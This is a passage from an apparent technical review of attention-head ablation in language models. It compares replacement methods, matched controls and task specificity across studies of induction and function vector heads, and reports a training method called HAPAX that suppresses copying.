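Yin and Steinhardt used mean ablation in their main experiments to avoid the off-distribution effects of zeros. They then repeated the few-shot tests using a vector of zeros and using the output of a different, randomly chosen head, which they call random ablation. They report that their findings held in both cases.

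Random ablation in this sense, where another head's output replaces the original head's, differs from resample ablation and is probably more disruptive. In Pythia 6.9B, each head can write to only 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, so another head's output will mostly point in directions that the original head cannot write to.

Function vector heads ranked higher under all three replacements. Because the replacements disturb later layers in different ways, this ranking is unlikely to come only from a fault in one of them. The size of each effect could still vary a good deal between replacements.

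The choice of replacement had more influence in Park and colleagues' study. They tested whether heads that became active during reasoning training mattered more than heads that were active only in the original model. In a pilot test with mean ablation, they separately removed five heads of each kind from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested it on problems from the AMC mathematics competition. Removing either group lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation hardly distinguished the two. In the main experiment, which used zero ablation, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads.

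Park and colleagues preferred zero ablation partly because mean ablation separated the groups poorly. This is a weak reason, because the two groups may matter about equally. The gap under zero ablation could come from the original model's heads writing larger constants rather than carrying more information. It could also be noise, since in the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing any one of three groups of heads raised the score on another competition, AIME 2024, from 40.0 to at least 50.0.

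Their stronger reason is that the prompts varied too much in length, content and stage of reasoning for them to build a good reference set for the mean. They interpret a large fall under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

### Which prompts go into the average

Few-shot prompts are more uniform, but the reference set matters even more for them, because a head's average output can itself contain the task. For a prompt $p$ from task $t$, the output splits into three parts:

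$$a_h(p) = \mu_h + \tau_{h,t} + \delta_h(p)$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the head's average over all tasks, $\tau_{h,t}$ is what it adds on every prompt for task $t$, and $\delta_h(p)$ is specific to the prompt. A function vector head should have a large $\tau_{h,t}$. If the three parts contribute 0.5, 1.2 and 0.1 nats to the right answer's lead, the ablations give very different results:

| Replacement | What remains of the head's output | Lead lost |
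|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompts for the same task | Constant and task parts | 0.1 |
| Mean over many tasks | Constant part | 1.3 |
| Zero | Nothing | 1.8 |

An experimenter who replaces a function vector head's output with its mean over prompts for the same task would conclude that the head hardly matters, even if it supplied everything the model had inferred about the task. This could well happen, because the mean can carry the task information itself. Function vectors are sums of these means, and adding them to shuffled prompts restored much of the lost accuracy in most models.

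Yin and Steinhardt replaced each ablated head's output with its average "across our task dataset", which presumably means across all the tasks. The large falls in accuracy support this reading, since averaging within a single task would have left most of the task information in place.

Averaging the head's output across a pool of tasks removes information about the current task only if the pool is varied enough. With 19 equally common tasks, each supplies about 5 percent of the average, but with only two, each supplies half. If several tasks are similar, such as translation into different languages, some of what they share would also remain in the average.

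A same-task mean would probably also distort a comparison with induction heads. On tasks such as opposites, an induction head's output depends mainly on the words in the particular prompt, which either average would blur. The same-task mean would therefore hide the contribution of function vector heads much more than that of induction heads. In classification, however, the same few labels recur in every prompt, so an induction head's average output on a sentiment task could still raise the logits of both "positive" and "negative". Mean ablation could then miss the head's role in recognising the labels.

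Optimal ablation has the same problem. Li and Janson fit the replacement constant to the set of prompts the experimenter is studying. If that set contains only opposites prompts, the best constant for a function vector head may represent "give the opposite". The ablation would then not hurt performance, and the head would seem unimportant. Fitting one constant to many tasks at once should prevent this, since no single vector could specify them all.

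Resample ablation and counterfactual ablation depend on how well the prompts match. Li and Janson found that resample ablation caused fairly little loss on a task where every sentence followed one template, but much more on the name-completion task, which uses several. An output taken from a sentence with a different structure can bring in information about the wrong word at almost every position. Counterfactual ablation needs an even closer match. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word one position out of line with the original prompt. Shuffling the answers in a few-shot prompt causes no such shift if every answer is one token long.

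### Which positions to ablate

An experimenter can replace a head's output at every token or only at some. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, explain how this choice can lead researchers to mislabel a head. They tested heads on repeated random tokens. At the last token only, they replaced a head's output with its average over 10,000 samples of ordinary text, then measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct next token.

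After "lamp river seven lamp river", for example, the next token should be "seven". The previous-token head does its part at the first "seven", and the induction head does its part at the last token. The circuit's structure therefore implies these results:

| Head | Ablated at the last token only | Ablated at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | No change | The model can't predict "seven" |
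| Induction head | The model can't predict "seven" | The model can't predict "seven" |

If the experimenter ablates a head at every position, a previous-token head can be mistaken for an induction head, because removing either one breaks the circuit. Ablating only at the last token distinguishes them, but makes the previous-token head look unnecessary. Running both tests resolves the ambiguity, because a head that matters only when ablated at every position must act at earlier positions in the prompt.

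In their single-component tests, Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position, which is a problem when prompts differ in length. If only one prompt has a 20th token, the mean at position 20 is the head's output on that prompt, and replacing the output with it changes nothing. They therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They also never ablated the first position, because it held the same padding token in every prompt and so carried no information. Heads often attend to that position when nothing else is relevant, so changing it could disrupt the model without removing anything it had learned from the prompt.

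Few-shot prompts further complicate averaging by position because words take up different numbers of tokens. The 20th token may be an arrow in one prompt and the second half of a word in another, so an average for position 20 would mix outputs from different parts of the pattern. Todd and colleagues avoided this by averaging each head's output at the last token of every prompt, wherever it fell.

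## Measures, comparison groups and task specificity

An experimenter can choose a sensible replacement and the right positions and still misread the result. The code may have removed something other than the chosen head, or the measure may already have been near its minimum. Removing random heads might reduce performance just as much, and removing the chosen heads might harm unrelated tasks equally.

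In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) checked for all of these problems in GPT-2 small. The main task was copying. Each prompt contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, as in "lamp river seven door. lamp river seven", where the next word should be "door". For comparison, Huang gave the model sums of two numbers between 1 and 20. Each task had 200 prompts.

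### Zeroing the right numbers in the wrong place

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer produces 64 numbers. The usual code joins them into a list of 768, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the residual stream. To remove the first head, the experimenter should set the first 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. Zeroing the first 64 numbers after the multiplication deletes part of the combined output of all 12 heads. Both lists have the same length, so the faulty code runs without an error message.

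A layer with two heads, each producing one number, shows the difference. Suppose the output matrix turns the first head's number into (3, 3) and the second head's into (2, −1):

| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| First head's contribution | 3 | 3 |
| Second head's contribution | 2 | −1 |
| Intact layer | 5 | 2 |
| First head removed correctly | 2 | −1 |
| First entry zeroed after the multiplication | 0 | 2 |

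The faulty method keeps half of the first head's contribution and deletes part of the second's.

Huang found this error in existing code that nobody had audited, then measured all 144 heads with both the faulty and the correct method. The two sets of results correlated at 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two unrelated lists of five would share no heads about 84 percent of the time, so the correlation is the better evidence that the faulty results were useless. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001.

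These results show how much harm the error does, but not how many published studies contain it. The error is easy to test for. Before each experiment, Huang's code checks that the intervention zeroes the chosen head's numbers and leaves every other head's numbers unchanged where they enter the output matrix.

### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small completed 99.5 percent of the copying prompts correctly and none of the sums. No ablation could lower accuracy on the sums because it was already zero. Accuracy on copying could fall, but only if an ablation did enough damage to change the model's top choice.

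Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in either case. On the copying prompts it averaged −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44 percent. Removing one of the heads that Huang later selected lowered it by about 0.41 nats on average, which would reduce the probability to about 29 percent. The correct answer could still be the most probable word, in which case accuracy would not change.

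A floor is especially misleading when an experimenter wants to know whether heads matter for one task in particular. These invented results show why:

| Task | Accuracy: intact | Accuracy: heads removed | Log-probability: intact | Log-probability: heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 99% | 80% | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Sums | 0% | 0% | −7.4 | −8.4 |

Judged by accuracy, the heads matter only for copying. But the correct answer lost 1 nat on both tasks.

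Log-probability has limits too. GPT-2 small can't do these sums, so a lower log-probability on them can't show that an ablation damaged its arithmetic. The model might only have become less likely to continue with a number. A continuous measure can also move in an unhelpful direction. Olsson and colleagues, for example, found that removing most other heads raised the token-loss difference.

### Comparing the chosen heads with other heads

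Huang zeroed each head separately on half of the copying prompts and selected the five whose removal lowered the log-probability most. Huang then tested those five on the other half.

A test on new prompts is necessary because the largest measured effects are partly luck. Suppose no head had any real effect, but the measurements varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. Ablating each of the top five of 144 heads would still appear to lower the log-probability by about 0.11 nats on average. On new prompts, this apparent effect would shrink to about zero.

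The new prompts also need a comparison group, because removing any head may do some harm. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 matched control sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five but included none of those five.

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
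| Random heads from any layer | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

No random set of either type reached 0.412. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected heads, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With $k = 0$ and $B = 1{,}000$, this gives 0.001, the smallest value the test can produce. The rankings of all 144 heads were also very similar in the two halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

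Huang removed the five heads one at a time, and each figure in the table is an average of single-head effects. The 1,000 random control sets therefore needed no new runs of the model, but the averages don't show the effect of removing parallel heads together.

Matching by layer matters because removing heads from some layers may do more general damage than removing them from others. The output of a head in layer 0, for instance, reaches every later layer. Crosbie and Shutova compared removing the top 1 and 3 percent of induction heads with removing the same number of random heads from any layer except the last. Their control matches the number of heads removed but not their layers. If induction heads are concentrated in layers where removing any head does more damage, the comparison will overstate the importance of induction.

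### The selected heads are not the known induction heads

Three of Huang's five heads are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11, the last layer. GPT-2 small's best-known heads for this kind of copying, called induction heads, are in the middle layers. Richard Zhe Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ranked the model's heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. The top five induction heads were two in layer 5, one in layer 6 and two in layer 7.

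The three heads in layer 0 can't be induction heads in the usual sense, because an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. They may do some basic processing that copying and many other tasks need. Huang used only zero ablation, so the damage could also come from removing a constant that later layers depend on. The real induction heads may be missing from the list because when one is ablated, others compensate.

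An ablation effect larger than a matched control's therefore doesn't show what a head does. Huang claims only that removing these heads has a reproducible effect larger than removing the controls, and explicitly doesn't claim that the heads perform induction.

### Five induction heads and the group around them

Wang removed the five induction heads together, along with a larger group they belong to. Wang identified this group from the model's weights alone. For every pair of heads in different layers, Wang calculated how closely the earlier head's write directions match the later head's read directions. A clustering algorithm then sorted the strongly connected heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads.

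The test used 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. In the intact model, the average loss was 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40 nats from copying. With the five induction heads replaced by their averages, the losses were 12.51 and 7.65. The gain fell to 4.86 nats, so the ablation destroyed about 61 percent of it. Wang broke the community down further and compared each part with five random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer:

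| Heads removed | Number | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Gain destroyed | Gain destroyed by matched controls: median | Gain destroyed by matched controls: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 0.09 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Main previous-token head | 1 | 0.03 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other members | 24 | 0.21 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Previous-token head and other members | 25 | 0.31 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
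| Whole community | 30 | 0.51 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing the previous-token head alone reduces the gain by 1.9 percent, and removing only the other 24 members of the group reduces it by 13.5 percent, but removing all 25 together reduces it by 72.9 percent. Some of the 24 can presumably perform the same function as the previous-token head, so this is a clear case of redundancy that neither separate ablation reveals.

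The row for the 24 other members also shows why one control set isn't enough. Ablating one of the five random sets removed 36.1 percent of the gain, almost three times as much as ablating the 24 heads being tested. That random set may have included some of the induction heads, which weren't among the 24. With only five controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or about 0.17, but the whole community's effect is so far above its controls that chance is an unlikely explanation.

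Removing the whole community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so although the community is important for copying, it isn't used only for copying.

### When no matched control exists

Wang repeated the experiment on other models. The last two columns compare controls matched by layer with controls that have the same number of heads but come only from outside the community. Each column gives the median of five random sets.

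| Model | Heads in community | Gain destroyed: five induction heads | Gain destroyed: whole community | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
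| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

A figure above 100 percent means the model predicted the second block worse than the first. In GPT-2 medium, removing the top five induction heads barely affected copying, the behaviour that defines them. An experimenter who ran only that test would have concluded that the heads were unimportant.

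In Pythia 2.8B, the community includes more than half the heads in 17 of the 32 layers. If it has 20 of the 32 heads in a layer, a layer-matched control also needs 20, but only 12 are left, so the other eight have to come from the community. Ablating the layer-matched control, which shared 222 of its 443 heads with the community, removed 90.5 percent of the gain. This could be because the control included so many community heads, or because removing that many heads from those layers would break copying whichever heads were chosen.

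The size-matched control helps distinguish these explanations. It removed 443 of the 581 heads outside the community but destroyed only 2.9 percent of the gain, so removing many heads is not enough to break copying. However, the control removed fewer heads from the crowded layers than the community ablation did, so some of that ablation's effect could come from nearly emptying those layers. If the ablation removed only a random half of the community, most layers would have enough other heads for a control matched layer by layer.

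In GPT-Neo, by contrast, ablating even random heads from outside the community removed 63.5 percent of the gain, so we can infer little about the community's role from the effect of ablating it. Wang treats the GPT-Neo result as a caveat, not as evidence.

### Harm to one task or to every task

Matched controls test whether the choice of heads matters. Specificity concerns the choice of task. Huang measured it by subtracting the harm on sums from the harm on copying:

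$$\text{specificity}(H) = \Delta_{\text{copying}}(H) - \Delta_{\text{sums}}(H)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average fall in the correct answer's log-probability when one head in the set $H$ is removed. The five selected heads scored 0.139 nats. Their effect on copying was 0.412 nats, so their effect on sums must have been about 0.273 nats, or two thirds as large.

The random sets had an average specificity of 0.011 nats, but about 8 percent of them scored at least as high as the selected heads, giving a p-value of 0.078. Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. Ablating the selected heads again harmed copying far more than ablating the controls did, but the selected heads' specificity fell to 0.056 nats, with a p-value of 0.274.

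This result fails to show task specificity but doesn't prove it is absent, because Huang used only one comparison task and the model couldn't do it. In DistilGPT2, the same method did find specificity. Ablating the five heads selected there lowered the log-probability by 0.586 nats on copying and by only about 0.09 on sums (p = 0.001).

Li and Subramani tested specificity with six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name-completion task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and challenge sections of a science exam. For each prompt, they selected the 10 percent of heads and MLP layers with the highest attribution patching scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of its 1,000 prompts. They zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks,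 using 200 new prompts per task.

If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, and $T$ is the set of tasks, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{|T|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

For example, if addition accuracy falls by 60 points without the addition circuit, and by an average of 59 without each of the other five circuits, the gap is 1 point. Li and Subramani measured these average gaps with their two versions of attribution patching, and also for circuits made of individual MLP neurons:

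| Circuit made of | Averaged gradients | Replaced gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Removing a task's own heads and MLP layers did hardly more harm than removing another task's. Replacing the components' outputs with averages instead of zeros still gave small gaps, of 1.6 and 6.9 points. The 5.4-point gap is an average across five models, and it was about 13 points in both Gemma 2 models but within about 1 point of zero in the other three.

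The choice of attribution method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.23. For two different tasks, the circuits found with averaged gradients had an overlap of 0.56.

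### Circuits dominated by MLP layers

These results are much weaker evidence about attention heads than the small gaps suggest. With averaged gradients, the circuit for an average prompt contained more than 60 percent of the model's MLP layers for every model and task. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 MLP layers, the circuit contained 24 components, 20 to 24 of which were MLP layers. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP layers would probably ruin its performance on any task.

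A floor on accuracy could also make the gaps look smaller. If removing either of two circuits takes accuracy to zero, the accuracy gap between them is zero, even if removing one lowered the probability of the correct answer far more. On Boolean logic, where guessing gives about 50 percent, the intact models scored only 57 to 88 percent, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

Li and Subramani also compared each circuit with a control, a random set of components from outside the circuit with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers. With averaged gradients, removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing the control, and the difference averaged 56 percent of the intact model's score. But an exact control is impossible in Gemma 2 2B, for the same reason as in Pythia 2.8B. A circuit with 22 of the 26 MLP layers leaves only four for the control.

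In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP layers and three attention heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The other two attended to tokens relevant to the task. They could be general-purpose heads that bring information forward, like a head that carries "big" to the final arrow in the opposites prompt.

For five of the six tasks, removing the components that belong only to that task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself. Only addition's exclusive components were more specific to their own task. Removing them lowered accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

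The prompts that Li and Subramani describe have no solved examples, so their study doesn't test few-shot learning. Applying their method to function vector heads would mean selecting heads separately for each few-shot task, such as opposites or translation, then removing each set on every task. Yin and Steinhardt averaged function vector scores over many tasks, so the heads they selected should be general across few-shot tasks by design. For those heads, the more useful comparison is with prompts that need no examples, such as an instruction to give the opposite of a word.

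### Double dissociation

Suppose that removing a set of heads, A, hurts task 1 but not task 2. Set A might have a role specific to task 1, or task 1 might simply be more fragile, so that almost any damage would affect it first. Testing another set, B, can separate these explanations:

| Heads removed | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Set A | 40% | 88% |
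| Set B | 87% | 45% |

Removing set B did not hurt task 1 more than task 2, so task 1 is not merely more fragile. Removing set A did not hurt task 2 more than removing set B did, so set A is not merely more important in general. The two tasks must therefore depend on the two sets to different degrees. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to compare patients with different brain injuries.

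Yin and Steinhardt found a similar pattern, in which function vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy and induction heads for the token-loss difference. But the two tasks were also scored with different measures, and a small effect on the token-loss difference doesn't show that ordinary prediction is unharmed.

Yang and colleagues come close to showing a double dissociation within a single task. Removing task-recognition heads mostly stops the model from giving valid labels, while removing task-learning heads mostly makes it choose the wrong valid label. The double dissociation would be complete if accuracy among valid labels stayed high without the task-recognition heads and fell without the task-learning heads.

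The clearest example comes from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, in which Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy whole words. They found the token-copying heads by testing which ones raised the probability of the next token in a repeated random sequence. To find the word-copying heads, which they call concept induction heads, they used names and words that take up several tokens, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that raises the probability of "ax" before "w" has appeared is probably carrying the whole word.

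The next experiment gave models a list of ten words followed by a matching list of translations, synonyms, opposites or exact copies. Each ablation replaced the heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text and was tested on 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama 2 7B, removing concept induction heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and opposites but not on copying nonsense tokens. Removing token-copying heads lowered accuracy only on copying nonsense tokens. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, as expected if either set of heads is sufficient for that task, like the two heads in an OR circuit. With its top 32 token-copying heads removed, the model paraphrased a passage it was asked to repeat.

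Feucht and colleagues found similar results in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, but removing token-copying heads had a less clear effect in Pythia 6.9B. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, which are common in few-shot experiments.

The finding about opposites supports Yin and Steinhardt's view that a model can do such tasks without literal copying. It distinguishes between two ways of carrying a word forward, but does not separate either of them from recognising a task. Without its concept induction heads, a model might still identify the task as giving opposites but fail on "big" because the word's meaning never reached the last token.

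## Heads needed in training and heads needed afterwards

Nearly all of the experiments so far changed finished models. They can show whether a head does some of the work now, but not whether the model needed that head in order to learn the task. The two questions have separate answers, which gives four possible cases:

| The head's history | Removing it from the finished model | Keeping it from forming in training |
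|---|---|---|
| It does the work now, and the model had no other way to learn the task | Accuracy falls | The model never learns the task |
| It does the work now, but the model could have learned the task another way | Accuracy falls | The model learns the task anyway |
| It helped the model to learn the task, then lost its role | No change | The model never learns the task |
| It never played a part | No change | The model learns the task anyway |

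An ablation can't distinguish a head that has lost its role from one that never had a role. This matters for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction heads help a model develop function vector heads during training, even though larger models do few-shot tasks nearly as well when the induction heads are removed after training.

### What appears at the same time

Olsson and colleagues based part of their case for induction heads on timing. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference stayed below 0.15 nats for roughly the first 2.5 billion tokens of training, then climbed to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads appeared abruptly during the same period. In one-layer models, which can't form induction heads, the difference stayed small throughout training.

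Copying would explain how the models' predictions changed. During this window, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues list several reasons for caution. For large models they had only about 15 snapshots of training, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. The model might also learn a general way to make layers work together at this point, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. Finally, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 could stay constant even if the mechanisms behind it change, because predictions at token 50 keep improving during training and maintaining the difference may require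 new mechanisms at token 500.

They therefore also changed the models' design. An induction head normally needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer to mark "river" as the word that followed "lamp". In the altered design, each head could mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The head learns $\alpha$ in training, and $\sigma$ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. With a share of 0.3, the key for "river" is 30 percent its own key and 70 percent the key for "lamp", so a second "lamp" can attend to "river" without another layer. One-layer models with this design did develop a large token-loss difference, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

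This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed how easily induction heads could form and the token-loss difference shifted too. But they consider it weak evidence about large models, where the mechanism could still change later in training. Both results are also about the token-loss difference, which is a poor indicator of few-shot accuracy.

### From induction heads to function vector heads

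Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads, function vector heads and few-shot accuracy through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens, at roughly 2.1 million per step), just before the window that Olsson and colleagues identified. Induction scores rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly. Function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens), and their scores rose gradually until the end of training.

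Few-shot accuracy began to rise around the time the induction heads appeared, long before the function vector heads appeared. Induction heads may have produced these early gains. But function vector heads could also have been present in a weak form that barely showed in the score, and eight checkpoints are too few to date either change precisely.

Yin and Steinhardt then traced the individual heads that finished training in the top 2 percent by either score. Many of the final function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores later fell as their function vector scores rose. The final induction heads, by contrast, had low function vector scores throughout.

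This one-way pattern is the basis for the claim that induction heads turn into function vector heads but never the reverse. It covers only the heads on two lists from the end of training, so it would miss a head that was strong midway but ended on neither. It also has at least one exception. Five of the 12 models in the study ended with some heads on both lists. At least one of the five must be a Pythia model, because only four of the non-Pythia models have enough heads for an overlap as small as those reported. Yin and Steinhardt presumably count these shared heads as function vector heads.

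A reverse change, from function vector head to induction head, is also harder to find. No function vector heads were established at step 1,000, so such a change could only have happened much later.

### Two conjectures

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads: the model learns simple copying, uses it as a step towards representing tasks, and stops using it in many heads once the better mechanism works. The histories of individual heads support this, as does the later appearance of function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt also point to how well larger, fully trained models perform without induction heads.

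However, some function vector heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint, which this conjecture doesn't explain. Yin and Steinhardt also argue for it because function vector heads are, on average, in deeper layers than induction heads, and deeper layers may do more complex work. This is weak support, because a head can't move to another layer during training. Any induction heads that become function vector heads must already be in the layers where function vector heads are found.

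A fall in a head's induction score also does not show that the head has become a top function vector head. Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters and 128 heads, in which 12 heads reached an induction score above 0.8 and then declined. The top function vector heads are the top 2 percent, or two to three of the 128, so at least nine of those 12 heads declined without joining them.

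The second conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head that seems to change roles would then be performing both, and its induction score would fall because its attention serves more than one purpose. This would explain why induction scores and function vector scores are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt object that accuracy still fell sharply when they removed function vector heads and spared the top induction heads, but many of the removed heads probably did some induction too.

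Neither conjecture follows from the histories alone. Even if every function vector head had begun as an induction head, the model might have developed function vector heads without that stage. Researchers have to intervene in training to find out.

### Attempts to remove induction heads during training

Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training. Singh and colleagues had clamped activations throughout training, but only in a tiny network trained on one task. Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads in language models and found copying hard to eliminate.

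Researchers first added a penalty for attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The attention pattern weakened, but the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying. Next they reset the weights of any head whose induction score rose above 0.3. In a model with 160 million parameters, this led to about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser's stored values for those heads, training stalled.

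They then left the heads alone and changed what the model learned from. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. It ignores the model's loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, the set of ignored positions is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\,j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j\,\}$$

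and training minimises the average loss over the remaining positions, $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In "lamp river seven lamp river", the second "lamp" counts because "seven lamp" is a new pair, but the second "river" doesn't because "lamp river" has already occurred. The model still reads every token, so its input still contains repetition.

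Şahin and colleagues trained one model this way and another normally. Both had 1 billion parameters, used the Pythia settings, and were trained on 41.7 billion tokens over 19,900 steps. HAPAX excluded the loss on 31.7 percent of those tokens.

### What happened to copying

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. Having fewer training targets didn't cause the drop, because a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions scored 93.5 percent on this test at step 5,000, compared with 93.7 percent for the ordinary model and 13.3 percent for the HAPAX model.

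Only one of the HAPAX model's 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, and its score rose gradually. Six of the ten heads with the highest scores lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

This last result points to a side effect of the method. When a token has occurred before, HAPAX trains on the next prediction only if the text continues differently from every earlier occurrence. Training therefore not only stops encouraging copying but teaches the model that whatever followed a token before will not follow it again. Şahin and colleagues also note that the method discourages repetition, and this affects how we should interpret the few-shot results.

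### What happened to few-shot tasks

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks, meaning tasks such as opposites and translation in which the model has to produce an answer and not pick it out of the query. Each prompt had five examples. In some tasks many queries share an answer, so the right answer can turn up among the examples by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version that used only examples with other answers:

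| Type of task | Number of tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, answer kept out of examples | HAPAX model, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling | 8 | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings | 4 | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge | 11 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation | 8 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
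| Classifying passages | 3 | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All tasks | 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

On average, the HAPAX model did about as well as the ordinary one on the standard prompts and better when the answer was absent from the examples. Şahin and colleagues conclude that abstractive few-shot learning can develop even with much less copying.

The averages are a poor guide to the size of the effect, because avoiding repetition lowers scores in one version of the test and raises them in the other. In sentiment classification, on standard prompts, where both labels usually appear among the examples, the ordinary model scored 64.6 percent and the HAPAX model 17.4. When every example had the label that was wrong for the query, the ordinary model scored 2.7 percent, presumably because it copied that label, and the HAPAX model scored 36.8. Neither result is strong evidence of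 which model learned the task better.

Translation and the tasks on word forms and meanings are fairer tests, because the answer almost never appears among the examples and the two versions give nearly the same results. Avoiding repetition may still help by ruling out a few wrong answers, but it can't supply the right one. The HAPAX model did better than the ordinary model at turning verbs into the past tense (78.2 against 55.3 percent) and nouns into plurals (76.6 against 63.9 percent). On opposites, the HAPAX model scored 2.2 percent and the ordinary model 0.7 percent, so neither had really learned the task.

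As expected, the HAPAX model did badly when the answer was in the query itself. Given three words and examples showing that it should pick the first, it was right 19.1 percent of the time, compared with 94.9 percent for the ordinary model.

The timing of the changes also weakens the argument that they are linked because they appear together. In two further pairs of runs, with the answer kept out of the examples, the ordinary and HAPAX models both stayed below 3 percent on abstractive tasks until step 3,000, then improved together. The ordinary models' token-loss difference had already peaked at 0.45 nats by step 1,600. In the HAPAX models it stayed near zero and then turned negative, even as few-shot accuracy rose. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the measure using only texts in which neither token 50 nor token 500 could be copied, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. The jump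 that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore probably marks the point when models learn to copy, and other kinds of learning from context develop more gradually.

Function vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them still lowered accuracy on abstractive tasks. Previous-token heads mattered less than in the ordinary model. Removing the top two took the ordinary model's accuracy almost to zero, whereas the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually. The ordinary model's result shows that it depended on those two heads, but not that every model must depend so heavily on previous-token heads to learn few-shot tasks.

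### Limits of the HAPAX result

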